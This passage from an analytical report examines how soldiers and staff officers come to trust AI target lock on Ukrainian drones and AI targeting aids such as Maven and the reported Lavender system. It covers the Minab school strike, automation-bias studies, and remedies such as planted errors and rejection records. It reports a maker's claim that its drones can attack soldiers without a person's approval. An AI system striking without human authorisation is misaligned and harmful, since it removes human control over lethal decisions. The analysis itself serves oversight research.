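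Software also influences the choice of target. A pilot with the call sign Mex told Pavlov and Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, that if he sets an aim point two or three kilometres from a car, the software will adjust to the car because it has learned to recognise vehicles. The Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, marks possible targets with green squares. According to *Ukranian Drones*, a repost of the full Times article, the squares often appear before pilots can spot the targets themselves. A pilot who approves a target she can't make out relies on the software to identify it as well as to fly the drone.

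Ukraine says a person must make every decision to strike, but it has no binding law on autonomous weapons. Crews also have a practical reason to keep that decision. In December 2025 the analyst Sergey Sumlenny said the front line was too chaotic for fully automatic strikes, which might hit friendly equipment, according to a BILD report reposted by OSINTukraine (2025). The founder of the company X-Drone says its quadcopters can attack soldiers without a person's approval if communications fail. The Times could not establish whether this has happened. Kakissis (2026) reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that by October 2026 President Zelenskyy was warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

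### From failed tests to regular use

Some early users were unimpressed. The commander of the National Guard's Typhoon drone unit, who goes by Michael, had tried a lock "a couple of times" with "quite inconclusive" results, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025). The lock worked only when the target stood out clearly from its background.

Another unit was sceptical of The Fourth Law's module at first but ordered a batch after a demonstration. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that a soldier saw the module track a moving target from 400 metres, and that test data showed hits on all of the first ten launches. Ten launches are too few to rule out a miss rate as high as 26%.

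Direct comparisons with manual flying can persuade crews to trust automatic target lock. Near the border village of Borysivka, Russian jammers stopped two ordinary drones from reaching a warehouse that a Russian drone team was thought to be using. A pilot called Lipa then locked a Bumblebee drone on to the building. It lost its signal on the way down but still hit the warehouse wall.

The Bumblebee had improved with its crews' help. During combat trials that began in the winter of 2024–25, pilots told the engineers which features worked and which did not. The developers also studied data from combat flights and released software updates for crews to download. Serhii, a pilot and technical consultant in the Khartia Brigade, said that at first only a professional pilot could fly it, but "now it can fly with a newbie". He had tested 15 drones of this kind and thought the Bumblebee was the best.

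Crews sometimes stick with a drone they do not yet trust much. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Ukraine had paused orders of the HX-2, an AI-guided drone from the German company Helsing, after problems in front-line tests (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems*, 2026). Helsing disputed this and said that more than six units had asked for the drone (Defence Industry Europe, *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*).

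A reporter for DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) joined an HX-2 crew near Pokrovsk. The motor failed to start on the first attempt, and cloud forced the crew to abort after take-off. On a later mission they hit a truck. Oleksandr Karpyuk, the unit's senior sergeant, said he would keep working with the drone. Helsing's earlier model, the HF-1, had also done badly at first, and the company had fixed it after hearing from crews. Karpyuk therefore seems to trust the drone partly because he trusts its maker, much as the Auto-GCAS test pilots trusted their system partly because they trusted its engineers.

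His unit has a support chat with Helsing, and Schmidt's technicians answer crews on the messaging app Signal. Neither account includes how long a fix usually takes. NORDA, founded in 2024, reached the fifth version of its software by summer 2025, which suggests a major update every few months, perhaps with smaller ones in between.

There is less evidence that trust spreads by word of mouth. CSIS reports that an older drone from the American company Skydio gained a bad reputation among Ukrainian forces because it could not withstand jamming. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine while developing a replacement. Companies also publicize their own successes, and NORDA lists hits on a bulletin board. Nobody seems to have traced how one unit's opinion of the target lock affected another's.

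### Hit rates and who supplied them

Published hit rates for manual FPV drones vary widely. A regiment commander put them at 20–40% in Ukrinform's *Efficiency of FPV drone use by AFU, Russian forces*. In July 2024, an unnamed Ukrainian official cited by The Christian Science Monitor gave 30–50% for most units and as little as 10% for new pilots. The table compares the most detailed manual figures with those for drones with automatic guidance.

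| Drone | Hit rate | Who supplied it | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual FPV | 43% of sorties flown, or 20–30% including missions the team declined | Jajcay, from his own team's record | Argues against NATO buying such drones |
| Manual FPV | 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for highly skilled operators | Front-line operators, to CSIS | Want better equipment |
| Various, with automatic guidance | 70–80% | Military bodies and companies, to CSIS | Some sell or promote the technology |
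| Bumblebee | Over 70% | The maker's sales pamphlet | Sells the drone |
| HF-1 | Over 50% | Karpyuk, to DW | Uses the drone and gets help from its maker |
| HX-2 | No figure | Helsing, which called early results "encouraging" | Sells the drone |

Most of the higher figures come from people who have a reason to want them believed. The official quoted by the Monitor also predicted that AI would raise hit rates to about 80%, and developers later reported that figure as a result. Still, a large gain is plausible. If a lock had turned four-fifths of Jajcay's jammed sorties into hits, his team's hit rate would have risen from 43% to about 68%.

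The figures may also measure different things. The Bumblebee pamphlet gives a rate for "autonomous terminal guidance", which may leave out drones that crashed before the pilot could engage the lock. If 60 of 100 drones got that far and 70% of those hit, the crew would see only 42 hits, about the same rate as Jajcay's manual drones. Schmidt's team also appears to have chosen some of Ukraine's best-managed units, so other units may not match their results.

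The lock probably helps novices most. CSIS says soldiers can learn to use automatic functions in 30 minutes to a day, whereas Jajcay describes a basic manual course of about five weeks. A pilot who hits 10% of targets by hand gains far more from the lock than one who hits 50%. But someone trained mainly on the lock will have little manual skill to fall back on when it fails, which was also a problem for Patriot operators.

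### Why trust can form quickly

A drone pilot can collect useful evidence about automatic target lock in months, whereas an F-16 pilot could fly for centuries without needing Auto-GCAS to save her. One drone pilot told the Times that he had flown more than 100 AI-assisted missions in 2025. If 60 of 100 attacks hit, the true hit rate is probably between 50% and 70%, an estimate precise enough to guide many decisions. In the beta model of trust, results arriving at this rate would also soon outweigh a crew's first impressions.

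Jajcay puts the materials for a manual sortie at about $500, which is inexpensive by military standards, and the crew may be several kilometres from the target. Crews can therefore try the lock before they trust it, and try it again after it fails. A pilot aboard an AI-flown fighter can't experiment so freely.

Jamming also makes it easier to choose the lock. Mex said of a 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to be a tank, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it." As with the bomb-disposal robots, when the alternative is so poor, heavy use of the lock is weak evidence that crews trust it. How often they choose it when their link is good would be better evidence, but none of the published hit rates separates strikes made with a good link from those made under jamming.

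### What a video of a hit leaves out

The drone's own video stops when the link fails, so the crew needs a second drone to see what happened. A second drone was watching at Borysivka, but one may not always be available. A crew that sees the outcome of 60 attacks out of 100, and counts 45 hits, will probably believe the hit rate is 75%. The true rate could be anywhere from 45% to 85%, depending on how many of the 40 unseen attacks hit.

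A drone can also lock onto a target and hit it without achieving anything, for example if the target was already destroyed. Nobody could tell whether the strike at Borysivka had harmed any soldiers. Most of the targets that Jajcay's team attacked had already been hit by another weapon, and the HX-2 crew's commander said its software still can't detect whether a target has been destroyed.

The lock does not prevent the more serious mistake of choosing the wrong target. During a NORDA demonstration, a test pilot turned his unarmed drone round and the screen briefly offered him a lock on the van he was sitting in. A crew that locked on to a friendly or civilian vehicle by mistake might see only an accurate hit. Published accounts describe crews reporting technical faults to makers, but they don't describe anyone routinely checking what the drones had struck. If no one does, crews will quickly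 learn how well the drone flies but get almost no feedback on whether they chose the right target.

Decoys could make the lock's record look better. Michael's unit found that the lock needed a target that stood out, and a decoy parked in the open stands out more than a real tank under trees. The crew would see more hits while destroying fewer tanks, just as a target-recognition aid's confidence scores can stay high when an enemy deceives it.

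### When the enemy adapts

Both armies keep changing the conditions under which a crew built its record. Soldiers have added nets, cages, camouflage and jammers. In April 2025 a Russian armoured vehicle with a jammer and heavy anti-drone protection kept moving after a Bumblebee hit it, until a second one stopped it. CSIS says that developers must keep retraining target-recognition software on new combat data because the enemy finds new ways to evade it.

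Even the lock's success against jamming may be partial. Axe writes that AI guidance has "largely solved" the problem Jajcay described. In the same month, DW quoted the HX-2 crew's commander as saying that his drone, like most, was vulnerable to electronic warfare. Both may be right, since a lock protects the last part of the flight but jamming can still stop the drone before then.

A long record can hide a sudden decline. If a lock hits the target in 140 of 200 attacks, but in only 20 of the next 50 after the enemy changes tactics, its overall hit rate is still 64% even though its recent rate is 40%. A pilot who could hit half the targets by hand would do better to stop using the lock, but she would keep using it if she relied on the overall rate. Crews need to give recent attacks more weight and keep separate records for different kinds of target and terrain.

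### Why some crews hold back

No published account seems to describe a crew switching the lock off in combat or refusing an order to use it. However, some experienced users prefer manual control for certain attacks. Technicians in the Khartia Brigade, which flies the Bumblebee, told the Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Michael said a skilled pilot with good equipment could match the 80% that developers advertised. The lock had trouble in summer and in woodland, and could not pick out weak points such as the thin armour at the rear of a tank's turret. But he thought it would be useful against cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads.

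This could be well-calibrated trust. By Okamura and Yamada's test, a pilot who hits 80% of targets by hand over a clear link is right to wait until jamming starts before using a lock that hits 70%. But Michael's 80% is well above the 30–50% that operators reported to CSIS for highly skilled pilots. If his pilots' real rate is nearer 40%, they may be rejecting a more accurate tool because they overrate their own skill.

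Distrust can also become outdated, and crews are less likely to notice because they stop collecting evidence about a function once they stop using it. Michael's comments date from March 2025 or earlier, before many of the updates. UNITED24 Media (2026) includes a photograph from April 2026 of a soldier in the "Taifun" drone unit, apparently Michael's, holding a new model of the "Marsianin", Russian analysts' nickname for the Bumblebee. The photograph doesn't show how often the unit uses the lock, but its commander's early doubts do not seem to have stopped it from trying a newer drone.

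## Staff officers and AI target recommendations

A Ukrainian drone pilot usually confirms a target through the drone's camera, but a staff officer approving targets at a headquarters may see only an image, a score and a summary assembled by software. She may approve many targets in one shift and never learn that one of them was wrong.

The best-known AI systems that recommend targets are the US military's Maven Smart System and an Israeli system that journalists reported under the name Lavender. Critics fear that officers approve whatever these systems propose. Soldiers in experiments have often been more cautious, but none of them were fighting a war or had a commander waiting for targets.

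### From data to a proposed target

Targeting software works in roughly four steps:

1. It gathers data, such as satellite images, drone video, phone records and old intelligence reports.
2. It searches the data for signs of a target. Maven uses computer vision, which recognises objects in images. Lavender reportedly scored people by how closely their data resembled that of known militants.
3. It combines the results with other records and puts them on a map or a list.
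4. An officer approves or rejects each proposed target.

Someone also has to choose the minimum score that puts a person on the list. Suppose software scores a million adults in a city, of whom 20,000 are fighters.

| Cut-off score | Fighters listed | Other people listed | Share of the list who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| Higher | 12,000 | 980 | 92% |

Both rows use the same software and data. With the lower cut-off, the software wrongly lists only 1% of non-fighters, but there are so many non-fighters that this 1% makes up a third of the list. A commander who wants more targets can lower the cut-off, and the officer who approves the names may not know that the list has become less reliable.

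How well a staff officer can check a target recommendation depends on the evidence behind it. If the software has labelled a building a barracks, she can look at a recent photograph, but if it has listed a man because of his phone records, she can't tell in a minute whether he lent the phone to his brother. A written summary helps only if it leads her to evidence she can test, and one from a language model may not give the real reasons for the recommendation. She may also fail to notice that the record behind the target is out of date, because everything on her screen may agree with it.

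### Maven in late 2026

Maven grew out of Project Maven, the Pentagon's first big AI programme, and runs on Palantir software. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000 people.

US Central Command reportedly relied heavily on Maven in the 2026 war against Iran. It gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days, and helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short time.

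The system has since spread beyond targeting to logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). A Pentagon official put the number of users at more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). A wider licence took effect on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*), and the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

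These figures measure adoption, and most of the 100,000 users presumably never approve a target. But an officer who has used Maven for months to find spare parts may also trust it when approving a strike, although a good record with spare parts is almost no evidence that it can tell whether a building is still a barracks.

### Why officers learn slowly from mistakes

A pilot knows within seconds if the autopilot turns the wrong way, but a staff officer who approves an AI target recommendation may wait much longer to learn whether it was correct. Video of an air strike can show that the missile hit the intended building, but not who was inside. The people who know are on the other side, and the attacker may not believe them. An investigation can take months, and by then the officer may have approved hundreds more targets or moved to another job.

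In Guo and Yang's model, missing feedback has the same effect as success, so an officer who rarely hears about mistakes would grow more confident with experience without becoming a better judge of the software. Suppose she approves 100 targets, ten of which are wrong. With the starting values and weights used earlier, her trust would reach 0.74 if she learned of all ten mistakes. If she heard of only one and assumed the other 99 targets were right, it would reach 0.95.

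### The claims about Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Lavender in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the Gaza war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. According to the officers, the army examined a sample of several hundred names, found that about 10% were wrong, and approved wide use of the system anyway.

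The Israeli military replied that it did not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

Researchers also disagree about whether operators had only seconds to decide. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of this were probably incorrect. They cite a Washington Post investigation and attribute Lavender's use to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. But *Black Box Warfare*, a 2026 study of Israeli soldiers, repeats the 20-second figure, according to a reader's comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The two accounts may be partly compatible, because an officer with plenty of time can still spend only 20 seconds on a target, especially if her commanders have already decided that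 the list is good enough.

If the figures are right, checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At 20 minutes each, it would take more than 1,500 shifts. A 10% error rate across the whole list would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked, though this is not the number the army attacked. Checking that a target is male would catch very few of those errors, since most men are not militants.

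The 10% figure is also less certain than it sounds. Analysts could check Lavender's results only against their own judgement, which may rest on the same intelligence. A figure from one month's sample may not apply to the list a month later if the cut-off or the way people use their phones has changed.

Even if every claim is true, the officers may not have had automation bias. An officer who approves names quickly because her commanders told her to treat the list as reliable is following a policy, much as the Patriot crews were in 2003. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction and hold senior commanders responsible for such a policy. Training the officer to be more sceptical would do little if her orders stayed the same.

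### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

The Pentagon has not published its review of the strike. Erfan, who writes a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in that review. They said flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. Their involvement makes this a serious allegation, but it is not an official finding. The newsletter's headline overstates their account, because AI was only one of the four causes they gave.

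In the best-described error, the site had changed but the military had not updated its intelligence record, according to Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Human analysts working from the same record could have made the same mistake, but AI could have made it more likely in at least two ways. The software may have presented the old record as a valid target, or it may have sped up the work so much that nobody looked for a newer image. The staffing cuts would have made the second problem worse, since Erfan reports that they fell on the office responsible for protecting civilians. The public accounts don't establish how much the AI mattered. To find out, investigators would need to know what the software displayed, who checked it and whether a recent image was available.

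On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Their warning was about such systems in general and is not evidence of what happened at Minab.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Software can compare thousands of old records with new images far faster than people can. This would help if the software had newer images, but it would confirm the mistake if it relied on the same old ones.

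The case also shows how slow and disputed feedback on a strike can be. President Trump blamed Iran before the investigation was finished. Almost seven months after the strike, the US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility. An officer who approved targets throughout the war would have learned nothing from Minab in time to change how she worked.

### Does knowing about AI help?

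People who know a little about AI may be the most inclined to follow it. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then usually received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

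They also scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. Among people who received AI advice, the predicted chance of changing an answer was 20% for those with no background. It rose to 25% in the middle of the scale and fell to 16% at the top.

The fall is less certain than the rise. The highest knowledge score in the sample was 0.86, where the published coefficients imply about a 19% chance of changing an answer, roughly the same as for people who knew nothing about AI. The study also didn't assign people to learn about AI, so some other difference between them could explain the pattern.

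A bigger difficulty is that the curve includes every change of answer, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong. Some of the people in the middle may have accepted more good advice. In practice rounds the average participant was right only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing is unlikely to do worse by following an AI's advice. Some evidence suggests that knowledge of AI also improved judgement. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that turned a wrong answer into a right one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

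In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had been to university. This time they analysed responses to right and wrong advice separately. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, skill at the task and background in AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two.

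The paper reports that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably includes people who agreed with the AI, so it may not show strong algorithm aversion. For the cadets, it is a share of 516 trials. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of them, which gives about 519 rounds with advice. The 516 trials therefore seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, got the same answer from the AI and kept her answer would count as having rejected its advice.

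The lower rate of following wrong advice is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. West Point's teaching on AI and combat decisions could explain it, but so could the school's selection of students, the fact that fewer than half of those invited took part, or the release of ChatGPT between the two surveys. A cadet who has ten seconds to look at a picture of an aeroplane is also better able to check the advice than many staff officers are, because the evidence she needs is in front of her.

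### A replica of a real targeting aid

*Black Box Warfare*, the study that repeats the 20-second figure, resembled the officer's job more closely. It used a detailed replica of an AI military targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract that Schneier reproduces, the study found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanations reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully.

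This is hard to reconcile with the reports that officers using Lavender approved names in 20 seconds. Those reports may have been wrong or described only a few officers. Or people may behave differently when researchers are watching and nobody is pressing them for more targets. The participants considered a small number of imaginary strikes, whereas an officer reviewing her two-hundredth name of the week may have stopped weighing each one.

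Aversion to an algorithm is also different from reluctance to strike, since a soldier can prefer a human analyst's recommendation to an AI's and still approve both. According to a reader's summary on Schneier's page, participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. If so, an officer may approve a wrong target because she wants to strike, with little regard for who or what recommended it, and better calibrated trust in the software would not prevent that mistake.

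### What senior officers say they would trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed experienced officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare officers for senior posts. He asked what would make them trust AI and describes the results in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026).

Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, in which each participant judges descriptions of a system whose features vary at random. If descriptions that included human control earned an average trust of 3.4 out of 5 and those without it earned 2.9, human control would have raised trust by about half a point, because chance decided which descriptions included it. According to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko varied nine features, covering how the military would use the technology, the results of using it, and how it would be overseen.

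Officers trusted AI for strategic decisions more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was more precise and when people kept some control. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against mission success. Oversight, particularly international regulation, also raised their trust. Officers of different ranks differed only slightly. Lushenko sees the results as evidence that service members do not defer to machines uncritically.

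Lushenko and Robert Sparrow found a similar mixture in an earlier survey of cadets. Kahn and colleagues say such military groups trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about how it should be used and overseen.

Lushenko (2023) warns in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can support using systems they do not trust. An officer might approve a system because her service has bought it, or because she expects the enemy to have one. If she then has to act on its recommendations, her doubts may make her check them carefully, or she may decide that checking them is someone else's job.

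The surveys show which features officers care about when they have time to think, but not how often the same officers would reject a target when they are tired and a general is waiting. An officer may sincerely say that human control matters to her and still spend only 20 seconds reviewing a recommended target.

### Twenty-two drone operators

In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) tested whether trust follows performance by putting 22 trained Army drone operators in a simulator for an hour each. The operators searched a busy civilian area for an important target while a target-identification aid reported armoured vehicles. They had to use the drone's camera to check that each reported vehicle was there. For half of the operators, 90% of the reports were right, and for the other half, 70% were.

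Scores on two standard trust questionnaires did not differ significantly between the groups. This suggests that even trained operators who check every report may not adjust their trust to match an aid's accuracy.

But the experiment was too small to establish this. The researchers had planned for 34 operators, but the pandemic left them with 11 in each group. That gave them about a 60% chance of detecting the large difference they expected and about a 20% chance of detecting a moderate one. Operators with the better aid did say they were more inclined to believe it over themselves when uncertain, by 1.36 points, and they rated it as more consistent. But each result came from a single question, and if the researchers picked these two questions from a few dozen, one or both differences could have arisen by chance.

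Fatigue may also have affected trust. Most operators arrived after a duty day of more than 12 hours. When Wilson and colleagues accounted for fatigue, operators trusted the better aid more, and the difference was largest among the most tired. Only 22 people were spread across two aids and three levels of fatigue, so the result is tentative and needs testing in a larger study.

An hour may also have given the operators too little evidence. If an operator sees ten reports from the 70% aid, there is a 15% chance that at most one will be false, and one false report in ten is what she would expect from the 90% aid. These operators could see within moments whether a vehicle was there, so a staff officer with slower feedback would need far longer to notice the difference between the aids.

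### Remedies for hasty approval

The design changes that work best against automation bias make people think critically about the machine's output and check it independently, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite. Four proposals for targeting try to do this, but there is little direct evidence about any of them from wartime headquarters.

The simplest rule is a minimum time for each approval. Ten officers who each work eight hours a day and spend 20 seconds on each target can approve 14,400 targets a day. With a five-minute minimum, they can approve 960. The rule would force commanders to choose which targets deserve attention, but it would also remove much of the speed they wanted from the software. An officer could also spend the five minutes looking at the same outdated record. The rule makes most sense for buildings, because they don't move during the delay. It also works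 better when the officer has to use the time for a specific task, such as finding the latest image of the site.

Commanders could also have testers slip known mistakes into the target list, such as a former barracks that is now a clinic, and count how many the officers catch. Airport security already tests its staff this way by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. Planted errors would give officers the quick feedback that real strikes don't, and a reason to read the evidence. An officer who caught all of 30 planted errors would probably be missing fewer than one in ten errors of that kind. However, the errors have to resemble real ones, and the system must reliably stop a planted target that an officer approves from reaching a weapon. Planting errors in exercises would be safer, though officers may be more careful there.

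A second reviewer helps if the two reviewers can make different mistakes. Suppose a list contains 100 wrong targets and each reviewer catches 70. If their misses are independent, only nine wrong targets get through. But if 20 of the 100 look right because the shared record is out of date, neither reviewer can catch those, and about 21 get through even though each reviewer still catches 70. The second reviewer should therefore work from a different source and should not know what the first one decided. A lawyer or an expert on civilian sites might notice things that another targeting officer would miss.

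The last proposal is to keep a record of rejected targets. If a system is known to be wrong 10% of the time and officers reject only 1% of its recommendations, they must be approving at least 90 wrong targets in every 1,000 recommendations. This would be clear from the record without an investigation. A rejection rate near 10% would be less informative, because officers might be rejecting correct targets and approving wrong ones. To check, a separate team would have to re-examine a random sample of both approved and rejected targets using new evidence. Commanders would also have to avoid treating rejections as a sign of slow work.

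Of the four, planted errors and records look the most useful, because they measure whether officers are catching mistakes. A time limit or a second signature can become a formality without anyone noticing. All four could also make officers too suspicious of the software, and that can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues point out that when the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, its Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. The planted cases should therefore include some in which the software correctly marks a site as civilian and other reports suggest it is a target.

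These measures also need staff. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to a congressional watchdog's report covered in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Outsiders cannot easily do the work instead. After the Pentagon renamed its main AI office the Super Intelligence Office, experts urged it to share more information with the public, as its predecessor had done, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).
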